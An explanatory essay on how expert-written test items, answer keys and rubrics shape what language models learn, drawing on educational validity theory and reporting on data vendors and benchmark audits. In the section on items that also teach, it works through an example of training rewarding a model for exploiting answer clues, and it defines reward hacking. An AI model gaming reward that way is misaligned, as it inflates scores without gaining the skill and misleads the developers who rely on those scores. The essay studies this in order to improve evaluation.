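# How expert-written questions, solutions and grading criteria shape what AI models learn as good reasoning

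## What a score on an expert-written question is meant to show

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay physicians, lawyers, mathematicians and other specialists to write questions, worked solutions and grading criteria. The companies use this material to test and train their models. They use the test score or training reward as a proxy for good reasoning. Researchers in educational testing have studied for decades when to trust such numbers, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI models.

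*The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005), a study of examinations for first- and second-year medical students, includes a question about chlorpheniramine, an allergy drug. The student has to pick the one effect that will not follow from a therapeutic dose. The options are dry mouth, sedation, a decrease in gastric acid production, drowsiness, and "all of the above". The correct answer is the decrease in gastric acid production, because chlorpheniramine blocks H1 histamine receptors, while histamine stimulates acid secretion through H2 receptors. A question and its answer key, the answer recorded as correct, together form an item, and the person who wrote it is the item writer.

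A medical school uses the question to decide whether a student earns a mark. An AI developer could similarly use it to test a finished model, recording whether the model picks gastric acid. The developer could also use it to train a model, by collecting many of the model's answers and adjusting the model so that answers matching the key become more likely.

### How models learn from items

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text and other data, much of it from the internet, and acquires broad knowledge.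 Expert-written items matter mostly in the next stage, post-training, where developers mainly use two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning means further training on a chosen set of examples. The training algorithm changes the model's weights so that the words of a pharmacologist's written solution become more probable after the chlorpheniramine question. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts. A verifier, which may be a simple program or another model, compares each attempt with the answer key or with a rubric (a weighted list of criteria for that task) and gives it a number called the reward. The algorithm then makes attempts with a high reward more probable.

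A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers; developers run a model on it without changing the model's weights. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. In the review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. Validity theory deals with whether matching the key shows that a model reasoned in several steps.

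### Constructs and two ways to miss them

Tests cannot measure a model's reasoning ability directly, as a ruler measures height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore treats a model's capability as a construct, the testing term for an ability that a test can measure only indirectly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

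Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself. The same mark on the chlorpheniramine item may be fair evidence that a student knows the side effects of common drugs, but close to worthless as evidence that the student can reason about a patient.

Messick described two threats to validity and held that both affect every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test fails to sample important parts of what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are manageable by hand, so a benchmark of AIME problems does not test arithmetic on large numbers.

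Construct-irrelevant variance means systematic differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. It can make a task too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge demands advanced reading skill, or too easy, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece. The chlorpheniramine item has both problems. A student who knows the drug well can miss the "not" and lose the mark, while one who has never heard of it can notice that sedation and drowsiness are practically the same effect, so neither can be the single right answer. Ruling out both raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in three. For AI benchmarks, *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists formatting artefacts, quirks in the answer key and leaked items as likely sources of this variance.

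One way to gather evidence of validity is to compare tests meant to measure the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity* does this with four mathematics benchmarks, MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench. If all four measure mathematical reasoning, scores on them should converge to some degree. But convergence alone is not enough to show validity. If a single pool of writers following the same house rules had written all four, their shared habits could also make the scores move together. Messick therefore asked for further evidence against rival explanations like this one.

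### What a longer test does to error

Classical test theory starts from an equation that Brennan (2021), in *Measurement Models*, calls "extraordinarily simple":

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the "true score" and E an error that averages zero. The name "true score" misleads. It means the average that a test-taker would reach over endless repetitions of the same testing procedure, so anything the procedure gets wrong in the same way every time is still inside T. For the present purpose it helps to split T in two:

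X = C + B + E

Here C is the score that the construct alone would produce, and B is the irrelevant systematic part, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose a model would score 60% on one type of question from knowledge alone, and a clue in every question adds 8 points, so the model answers each question correctly with probability 0.68. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the score, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.68 × 0.32 / n).

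| Number of items | Construct (C) | Irrelevant part (B) | Typical random error (E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 60 | +8 | ±9.3 |
| 100 | 60 | +8 | ±4.7 |
| 400 | 60 | +8 | ±2.3 |
| 10,000 | 60 | +8 | ±0.5 |

Adding items makes the score more precise, but it still measures the wrong quantity. With 25 items the score may well be 60 by luck, while with 10,000 it will almost certainly fall between 67 and 69.

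Random errors shrink because they point in different directions and cancel, whereas the clue shifts scores the same way every time. Quirks would also cancel if each item had its own unrelated one, so their overall effect depends on how many independent sources they have. If ten writers each shift scores by about 5 points in independent directions, the average shift is typically 5/√10, or about 1.6 points, whether each writer contributes ten items or a thousand.

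The usual quality statistics do not detect this. Reliability, the standard index of how consistent scores are, reflects only random error. In three of Downing's four examinations, the flawed items (those that broke an established rule of item writing) were more reliable than the unflawed ones after an adjustment for test length. Benchmark builders often don't estimate even random error, which is easier to measure. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

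A developer who only wants to rank models can ignore B if it is the same for all of them. If B differs between models, the ranking can be wrong. A model with C = 55 and B = 8 scores 63, so it looks like a better reasoner than a model with C = 60 and B = 0, which scores 60.

### What good reasoning could mean

All of this assumes that C is settled, but for reasoning it isn't. Bean and colleagues found that 18.5% of the benchmarks targeted reasoning. They also found that 47.8% of the definitions benchmark builders gave, across all phenomena, were contested.

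In the narrowest sense, good reasoning means getting right answers. The chlorpheniramine item would suit this meaning after some rewording, and so would any item whose answer a program can check, such as a number or code that must pass certain tests. Such items are easy to score, and the results are hard to dispute. But they leave much of the reasoning unmeasured, since a right answer can come from recall, elimination or luck.

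For someone who takes good reasoning to mean sound steps, the item has to ask the model to explain which receptor the drug blocks, which receptor controls acid secretion, and why blocking the first does not affect the second. The item writer then has to supply a worked solution or some other way to check the steps. A correct route that the writer never thought of may lose marks, a risk the multiple-choice version did not have.

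In medicine or law, a score is often meant to show judgment that other experts would accept. A question might describe a 78-year-old man with hay fever, an enlarged prostate and a recent fall, and ask the model to advise on treatment. Many physicians would avoid a sedating drug that can also make it harder to urinate, but they would differ over what to offer instead, how much to explain and when to see the man again. A rubric can list what a good reply contains, but its writer has to decide which of those differences should affect the score.

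Whether a writer's preferences contaminate the score therefore depends on the construct. Messick's example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas. That skill might count as irrelevant variance in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teaching standards of 1989 made it part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Similarly, if the construct is acceptance by experts, then writing the way experts like is part of what the score is meant to measure. But the experts who wrote the items are a small sample of their profession, and a model can come to agree with them without agreeing any better with their colleagues.

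Researchers dispute whether a language model's right answers show sound reasoning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes models that do well on established reasoning benchmarks but find tasks in invented languages difficult. The paper rejects the explanation that these tasks test something other than reasoning, because it counts abstraction that is sensitive to meaning as a necessary part of much that people call reasoning. It also suggests that at least some of the benchmarks have weak construct validity, and concludes that comparing outputs with answer keys is not enough to assess reasoning. The argument depends heavily on the premise about what reasoning includes. A developer who needs only right answers about drugs could accept the results and disregard the conclusion.

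### When the item also teaches

In an examination a flawed item distorts a score. In training it does that and also becomes something the model earns reward for learning.

A model with no knowledge of chlorpheniramine might answer the item 30 times during reinforcement learning. In 15 attempts it picks blindly among the five options and is right 3 times. In the other 15 it rules out sedation and drowsiness, picks blindly among the remaining three and is right 5 times. The verifier returns 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 8/30, or about 0.27. Many training methods make attempts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Measured against that average, the elimination attempts total 5 − (15 × 8/30) = +1 and the blind guesses total 3 − (15 × 8/30) = −1, so the update makes elimination more likely.

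It also favours the right answer to this one question, which is a real fact about the drug. But when the next question with two synonymous options is about a different drug, only the habit of eliminating those options will help. If some attempts had recalled the receptors correctly, they would have matched the key every time and gained more than either kind of guess. So a model tends to learn to rely on such a clue when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A wrong answer key is worse, because sound attempts receive 0 and only attempts that share the writer's mistake receive 1.

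One bad item among many thousands probably does little harm, by the same arithmetic as in the table, because unrelated errors push the weights in different directions. A flaw that recurs, because one person wrote many of the items or every writer followed the same instructions, pushes them the same way each time. The developer wants training to raise C, but the reward rises just as readily when B does. AI researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

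Exams also affect what students learn, because teachers prepare classes for the test they expect. Messick counted effects on teaching and learning among the consequences that a judgment of validity has to consider. But a mark on one question doesn't directly strengthen whatever habit produced the student's answer, whereas a reward does roughly that to a model.

### Where models are unlike students

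Psychologists developed these concepts for people, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to using human tests on models. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a value, but the robot has no pulse. Test developers choose and calibrate items on a particular human population, so a score from outside that population may mean something else or nothing.

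The formal requirement is measurement invariance. Write ξ for the construct, X for the score and g for a group of test-takers. Invariance holds if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers with equal ability should have equal chances whichever group they belong to. For the chlorpheniramine item, a student and a model with the same grasp of pharmacology would have to be equally likely to pick gastric acid. There are reasons to doubt it. A hurried student misreads "not". Models have weaknesses of their own, and Sühr and colleagues point to research in which the order of the options changed results and in which models did better when the correct answer was a common string of text. At the same C, then, B can differ between the student and the model, perhaps even in sign.

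Examiners also rely on regularities in human learning that models may lack. A student who solves hard problems in a subject can usually do the easy ones, so a short test of hard items supports a broad conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Models are also trained on more text than any student has read. Developers use text from across the internet, including past examinations, and then large sets of purchased items, so models may usually be in the position of Messick's musician who already knows the piece.

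The objection from Sühr and colleagues is strongest against claims that a model has a human trait, such as "intelligence" inferred from an IQ test. A developer who claims only that a model answers pharmacology questions correctly doesn't need to attribute a human trait to it. Messick defined scores broadly enough to cover groups, institutions and objects, so his account of validity doesn't require the test-taker to be a person. The definitions in testing theory apply to models more readily than its empirical findings do. In three of Downing's four examinations, students found the flawed items harder than the sound ones. The same items might be easier for a model, and only experiments on models can settle that.

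## Who writes the items, and under what instructions

AI developers publish some of their tests but very few of the items they buy for training, and the contracts are mostly secret. Outsiders piece the process together from papers about benchmarks, data companies' advertising and journalists' interviews with the writers. The main steps look much the same across these sources. A developer orders items in some field from a data company, which recruits specialists and gives them guidelines. Each specialist drafts an item, usually checks that a current model fails it, revises it after review and gets paid. The writer has to satisfy someone at every step, and doing so doesn't always make the item more valid.

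### The order and the brief

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature that Longreads excerpted. People across the industry described the same pattern to him. A developer finds, for example, that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a company such as Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, to find chemists. The chemists write enough for a batch, then stop while the developer checks how it affects the model. The developer may then order more, ask for something different, such as work from organic chemists only, or go to another supplier. The topics the chemists write about therefore depend on the model's latest weaknesses, whereas a medical school would normally plan an examination from a list of what students should know.

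*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the brief for 100 programming tasks that Toptal, a marketplace for freelancers, had engineers write. The tasks were for coding agents, models that work through a task on their own with software tools. The brief told the engineers to write each request as a senior engineer would assign it, stating what the change should achieve but never how to make it. Difficulty had to come from reasoning. A task could depend on an unwritten convention if an agent could discover it from the code, but not on a fact that appeared nowhere in the project. A task also could not require a particular solution unless the request signalled it. These rules excluded several kinds of construct-irrelevant difficulty, which is difficulty unrelated to the skill being tested.

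It also encouraged authors to combine two kinds of work in one task, such as making code faster while handling errors properly, because tasks with only one kind are usually too easy. This is a sensible way to produce hard tasks, but it skews the collection towards combined work, and everyday engineering requests may not follow the same pattern.

### Recruitment and screening

Applicants to Mercor talk on camera to an AI interviewer. Those who get an offer sign a contract, go through a background check and install monitoring software. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video post-production work, screened about 50 candidates with a portfolio review, a short video interview and a calibration exercise, and accepted 20. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark covering several professions, had candidates take an exam in their field and then write a trial task under the project's real instructions.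 A senior annotator reviewed the trial and returned or rejected work that fell short.

A trial task rewards candidates for writing what the senior annotator expects. This is a good way to get the consistent standards the Xpertbench team wanted. It also means that the people who pass share a house style before they write their first paid item, and the quirks they share don't cancel out across items the way unrelated quirks would.

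Companies also select for prestige. About 61% of the Xpertbench contributors came from leading Chinese universities and research institutions. For *APEX-Agents*, Mercor's benchmark of office work (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), 256 people with an average of 12.9 years' experience wrote and reviewed the tasks. They included former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers. If such a test is meant to measure judgment that other experts would accept, it represents experts at elite firms much better than those in a small-town practice. The wider workforce is more mixed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

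### What the guidelines ask for

Scale AI, another large data company, has published its rules for writing rubrics. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance. The company discouraged exam-like questions and asked for ones that the writers, their colleagues or their clients would care about. For each question, the writer listed 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to be "atomic", meaning that it tests exactly one thing. It also had to contain all the information a grader needs and be objective enough for most readers to agree whether a response meets it. The list had to cover every aspect of a perfect response without repetition. The writer gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

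*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) also required atomic criteria that don't overlap and together cover the ideal response. The guidelines for *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from daily life and work, prioritized objective criteria, and about 40% of the benchmark's 4,014 criteria name a specific number, event or document.

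These rules make grading more consistent, but they also encourage criteria that fit into one checkable sentence. "States that the filing deadline is 30 days" passes easily, while "gives sensible weight to the client's dislike of risk" will probably be sent back. So a writer who wants a rubric accepted has a reason to fill it with facts, even where the expert's skill lies in weighing them.

Companies set different rules for writing grading criteria, and the differences affect scores. Scale's PRBench has about 18 criteria per task, many of them optional. Mercor's APEX-Agents has about four, all essential, and a response that misses one fails the task on Vidgen and colleagues' main measure, so the same legal memo could earn most of the credit under Scale's rules and none under Mercor's.

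### Drafting a task that the model fails

Toptal's task authors first wrote a short draft containing the request, the exact version of the project and a plan for grading. A reviewer approved the draft or sent it back, and drafts that almost met the standard were not approved. The author built the task only after approval, then wrote a reference solution and confirmed that it scored 100% while the unchanged project scored 0%. Authors could use AI to set up the software environment but not to come up with the task or solve it.

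This procedure catches broken graders, but it ties the grader to one person's solution. Toptal told authors to test only behaviour visible from outside the program, so that any reasonable solution could earn full credit. The developers also checked that the grader accepted a different valid solution, but only for 35 of the 100 tasks.

The author then ran a leading model, Claude Opus 5, on the task five times. If it scored zero every time, the author had to investigate, because a broken grader produces the same result. Toptal later chose the final 100 tasks partly for how difficult they were for current models. Mercor's contributors tested their tasks on several leading models while writing, so they could make the tasks harder. The clinical comparison kept a task only if three leading models averaged below 0.60 on its rubric.

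Workers told Dzieza that some orders accept only "stumpers", tasks that make the model fail. Such an order rewards ambiguous wording as much as hard reasoning, unless a reviewer can tell the difference. Stumpers also get harder to write as models improve. One linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one.

### Review, pay and acceptance

Toptal's recorded reasons for rejecting submitted tasks include untested reference solutions (four cases), weak or broken graders (three) and tasks or projects that were too small (three). These are all faults in individual tasks, and a reviewer who sees one task at a time can't notice that forty others have the same structure.

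Reviewers also find only the problems they look for. At the end of the PRBench project, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the agreement rate was 93.9%. This is good evidence that few criteria were false, but weak evidence that no important ones were missing. In the clinical comparison, the second clinician also had to look for missing criteria.

Mercor ran a stronger check by having experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks do 96 of the 480 from scratch. They found a minor problem in 10% of those 96, even though every task had already gone through several rounds of review. The company then applied the fixes to the rest of the set. The writers had estimated that these 96 tasks would take an average of 1.70 hours each, but the experts took 1.37, so the writers somewhat overestimated how demanding their tasks were.

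Pay rewards speed. Software on Mercor workers' computers tracks their time, and workers told Dzieza that they risked removal if they exceeded the target for a task. For one retail specialist who wrote prompts meant to stump a model, the target fell from eight hours to five, then three and a half. She turned off the tracker and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her prompt too hard to answer, although data companies strictly forbid such help. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

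Writers can probably get a second task accepted most quickly by varying the first. This is an inference from the incentives. Dzieza documents the time pressure and the forbidden use of AI, but not writers reusing templates.

The developer makes the final decision on a batch, and may judge it by how training on it changes a model's scores. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*, report that feedback from training runs let Mercor redirect its experts to "concrete gaps" in a model's performance. This saves the experts' time, which is expensive. But scores partly reflect things other than the skill the test is meant to measure, so a developer who orders more of whatever raised them will get more data that teaches those things along with the skill.

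### How large the trade is

Most of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. In February, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) gave valuations of $10 billion for Mercor, $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, but Dzieza reports a company figure of around 30,000 working each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates.

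Pay varies widely. According to a Bloomberg report from November 2025, summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, and Surge offered up to $1,000 to startup chief executives and venture capitalists. Dzieza describes a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people labelled Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project and invited them to do the same job for $16.

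Bloomberg also reported that Mercor paid its experts over $1.5 million a day, or roughly $550 million a year. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $350 a week each. The pay and headcount figures are some months apart, but they suggest that most of these experts work only a few hours a week. An interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* later put Mercor's annualised revenue at $2 billion, double the figure of about four months earlier. Nobody publishes a reliable total for the industry, but Dzieza puts it in the billions of dollars, with about half a dozen AI companies buying in bulk.

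The job advertisements seek people as different as chefs, private investigators and experts in the humour of North American teenagers, but the finished items are less varied. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data*, a catalogue of ready-made training sets, lists the sizes of four collections, which total 28,178 tasks. Software engineering and command-line work account for 22,000 of them. One of the other two collections covers professional work and has 830 tasks in finance but 40 in accounting.

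### The work that items leave out

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks that make them up. A language model matched benchmark prompts to the tasks. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, had at least five matching prompts, and only 208 occupations had at least one such task.

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
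| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Six of the 22 job families had no covered occupation. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

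This is construct underrepresentation if someone reads the scores as measuring how well models do the work of the whole economy. Suppose benchmarks cover 10% of working hours and a model does 70% of that work well. Across all hours, its share could be anywhere from 7%, if it fails at everything else, to 97%, if it succeeds at everything else. A random 10% would allow a much better estimate, but Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill and tasks that language models could plausibly speed up. Benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but include very few of the tasks done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

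These gaps don't necessarily undermine a narrower claim, since a test of corporate law doesn't need to include chefs. But items also leave out parts of the jobs they do cover. The official task list for lawyers includes presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants, which are hard to turn into a prompt and some files. When Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers before writing APEX-Agents, they reported spending only 47% of their time on core activities. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. The breakdown that Mercor shared with its task writers covered the core activities.

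Mercor sells the material that would fill the gaps, so it gains from finding them, and some of its choices lower the coverage it reports. It excluded benchmarks that leading models had largely solved, limited the number of benchmarks per job family, and counted only tests in which a model carries out work, which rules out questions like the chlorpheniramine item. The company calls the results provisional, but independent research also found gaps. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks and found them concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which it puts at only 7.6% of the US labour market.

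### The same suppliers for training and testing

Mercor uses some of the overlap as a selling point. Its catalogue of training data includes sets named after public tests, including its own APEX-Agents and other organisations' GDPVal, BrowseComp and HLE. On the APEX-Agents web page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor advertises training sets "built by the same expert network". It forbids customers to train on the public test items themselves.

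Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes how the company trained an open model on 1,928 tasks that had the "same shape" as its benchmark but shared no prompts or simulated companies with it. The share of benchmark tasks that the model completed rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The rise could come from better professional reasoning, familiarity with Mercor's way of setting and grading tasks, or both. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks from a different team, so at least some of what it learned was useful beyond Mercor's items.

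Developers can also use material from a test to train models. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark made from real freelance jobs, stores experts' comments on models' answers partly so that developers can use them to retrain agents.

The five leading AI labs all use Mercor, according to the company's *Frontier data for frontier AI*. Writers also move between projects and platforms. According to an account that Longreads featured, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

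The claim that the same people write both training items and tests is an inference. "The same expert network" may mean the same people or different members of a very large pool. Overlap seems likely because projects are short and workers keep applying for new ones, but Mercor could have kept the 256 writers of its benchmark away from training projects. The claim that writers follow shared guidelines is also partly an inference. The matching format of Mercor's two sets suggests common instructions. The similar rubric rules at different organisations could come from copying, shared customers or workers bringing their habits from one organisation to another.

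Even less is known about the tests that developers keep private. Mercor's contracts forbid workers who discover the customer's name from revealing it, even to colleagues. One writer Dzieza interviewed spent hours on each set of prompts, ideal answers and criteria without learning whose model they were for or what the project was for. Interviews with writers may therefore never show which items developers used for training and which for testing.

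## How the wording of a question changes what it measures

Educational testers published rules for writing test questions, or items, decades before AI companies began buying questions. The most detailed rules cover multiple-choice items, which have a stem that asks the question and several options. One option is correct, and the wrong ones are called distractors. Many AI benchmarks use this format, and some developers train models on it.

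### Rules for item writers

*A review of multiple-choice item-writing guidelines for classroom assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) lists 31 guidelines. Eight concern content, such as testing one specific thing per item and avoiding trivia, opinions and tricks. Most of the others concern form. The stem should contain the central idea without padding, and should avoid "not" and "except". Only one option should be right. The options should be similar in length, content and grammar, and should not overlap. The wrong options should all be plausible, and students' typical mistakes are a good source of them. Three options are usually enough.

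In *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006) turned such advice into a checklist. They collected 32 guidelines from the literature, looked for violations in 250 questions from a nursing department in Hong Kong, and kept the 19 guidelines that the question writers had broken. Four reviewers then checked all 2,770 questions that the department had used over five years and found at least one flaw in 46.2% of them. The most common flaws were unclear wording (7.5% of questions), a negative stem (6.9%) and implausible distractors (6.6%). In 5.6% of questions, there were several right answers or none.

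The teachers were trained nurses, but 46.0% of the questions they wrote had a flaw, similar to the 44.8% for questions from published test banks. Evidently, someone can know a subject well without knowing how to write sound questions about it. Questions that asked students to apply their knowledge were flawed far less often (18.6%) than those that asked for recall or basic comprehension (48.9%).

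### Clues and confusion

*The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (Moore, 2026) sorts the 19 flaws by their expected effect on the test-taker. Five of them give clues to the answer. The correct option may be the longest, repeat a word from the stem, be the only one that fits the stem's grammar, or combine elements that recur in the other options. The wording may also let the test-taker deduce the answer without knowing the subject. One benchmark item asks who has blood and parents, and the options are a person, a blood bank, a vein, capillaries and a hospital.

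Six flaws make a question confusing: unclear language, a stem without a clear question, unnecessary information, numbers out of order, negative wording, and vague terms such as "often". Moore made no firm prediction about the other eight flaws, which include "all of the above" and implausible distractors.

Clues in a question raise scores and confusing wording lowers them, so the two effects can cancel in an average. If one item in ten has a clue that adds 30 percentage points to its success rate, and another one in ten has wording that subtracts 30, the average score stays the same. But a model that notices clues and copes with confusing wording will still outscore an equally knowledgeable model that does neither. In training, models earn reward for exploiting clues and get none for some sound attempts at confusingly worded questions.

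### Repairing one item

Downing's chlorpheniramine question has both kinds of flaw. A repaired version should still test whether the student knows that the drug blocks H1 but not H2 receptors. Asking only which effect the drug causes would not test this, because anyone who has read the packet could answer "drowsiness".

| Part | Original | Problem | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stem | Which effect will not follow from a therapeutic dose of chlorpheniramine? | A hurried reader can miss "not" | Histamine has all four of these effects. Which one continues after a therapeutic dose of chlorpheniramine? |
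| First option | Dry mouth | The drug causes this through a different kind of receptor | Airway narrowing |
| Second option | Sedation | Means almost the same as drowsiness | Wakefulness |
| Third option (correct) | A decrease in gastric acid production | Much longer than the others | Acid secretion |
| Fourth option | Drowsiness | Means almost the same as sedation | Gut contraction |
| Fifth option | All of the above | Knowing one effect of the drug is enough to reject it | Removed |

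The three new distractors are all effects that histamine produces through H1 receptors. The repaired item has fewer options than the original but is harder to guess. A student who spots the synonyms in the original can narrow it to three options, but must still choose among all four in the repaired item. A student who knows only that the drug causes drowsiness can narrow the original to two options and the repaired item to three.

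Repairing a question can easily introduce new clues. Itching, sneezing and airway narrowing would also be correct as distractors, but acid secretion would then be the only option unrelated to allergy. A student who knew only that chlorpheniramine treats allergies could pick it out. The repaired item also has drawbacks, since it no longer covers dry mouth and assumes that the student knows more physiology. Finding out whether it measures pharmacology better than the original takes evidence from test-takers, because the rules alone can't settle it.

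### What flaws did to students' results

The best-known evidence comes from Downing, who randomly selected four basic-science exams for medical students. Three raters classified every item as sound or flawed without seeing how students had performed. Depending on the exam, 36% to 65% of the items were flawed, and these were 0 to 15 percentage points harder than sound items measuring the same construct. Across the four exams, 646 students (53%) passed on the sound items and 575 (47%) on the flawed ones.

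The gap varied widely, from a pass rate one point higher on the flawed items in one examination to 35 points lower in another. The median difference was 3.5 points, so one examination probably accounts for much of the total. Tarrant and colleagues add that removing the flawed items would have turned 10–15% of the fails into passes. Flaws had little effect on reliability or the other usual quality statistics.

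Moore had a program check 1,230 items for the 19 flaws and compared the results with students' response times. Students took longer on items with confusing flaws: 14% longer in the US medical licensing examination, 19% in a university database course and 29% in primary-school mathematics. These figures account for the number of options and the length of the stem and options. Students were no faster on items with clues. The program may have flagged repeated words that students never noticed, or clues may help students answer correctly but not faster.

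Longer times did not reliably mean lower scores. In the licensing and mathematics items, none of the three groups of flaws had a significant overall effect on difficulty. The licensing items had been professionally edited, and only 4.6% of them had a confusing flaw, but 29.9% had a clue. In the database course, whose instructors probably had little training in item writing, the figures were 41.5% and 39.6%. If the items AI companies buy resemble the licensing items, review will have removed most of the confusing wording but left many of the clues, which a model can learn to exploit.

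### An audit of AI benchmarks

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the nursing checklist to AI tests. Its toolkit checks for contamination by searching the web for the stem and correct answer, then having a language model decide whether the item appears there in the same or nearly the same form. It checks for shortcuts by having models answer without seeing the stem. It checks for writing errors by giving a model one rule at a time, with a definition and six examples, and asking whether the item breaks that rule.

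The researchers compared these judgments with 8,042 human ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The best judges reached 0.44 for contamination, 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.53 for writing errors. The judge that reached 0.53 for writing errors reached only 0.33 on questions written for students. In the AI benchmarks, that judge was right about writing errors 82% of the time, but a judge that passed every item would have been right 74% of the time. The toolkit is therefore better suited to comparing whole benchmarks than to rejecting individual items.

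The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven of them, over 90% of the items seemed to have at least two writing errors, a level educators consider unacceptable. Benchmarks taken from student examinations had fewer writing errors, but their items were online more often, partly because flashcard and tutoring sites had copied them. MMLU is a widely used test covering 57 subjects, and the toolkit found 45% of it online. It also found 47% of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

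Ten models from four companies averaged 85% on the MMLU items that were online and 75% on the rest. But they did slightly worse on the online items in TruthfulQA, and the average difference across benchmarks was only about two points. The fact that an item is online also doesn't prove that any particular model trained on it.

Writing errors showed a more consistent pattern. In all 11 benchmarks where a comparison was possible, models were less accurate on items with two or more writing errors, averaging 75% against 84% on the other items. Removing those items also changed the order of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Part of this change came from having fewer items, since Gemini ranked second and Claude third in random subsets of the same size. The writing errors therefore account for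 about one of the two places that Gemini and Claude each moved. Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts left the order unchanged.

### Answering without the question

Models can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers concluded that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easier than producing a right answer.

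One recommended alternative to multiple choice is to hide the options, let the model write its own answer, and have a second model check whether it matches the answer key. On difficult mathematics problems, where a program could verify the answers, even a small matching model agreed with the program almost perfectly (0.97 on a measure of agreement similar to kappa). Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that could not produce the answer themselves.

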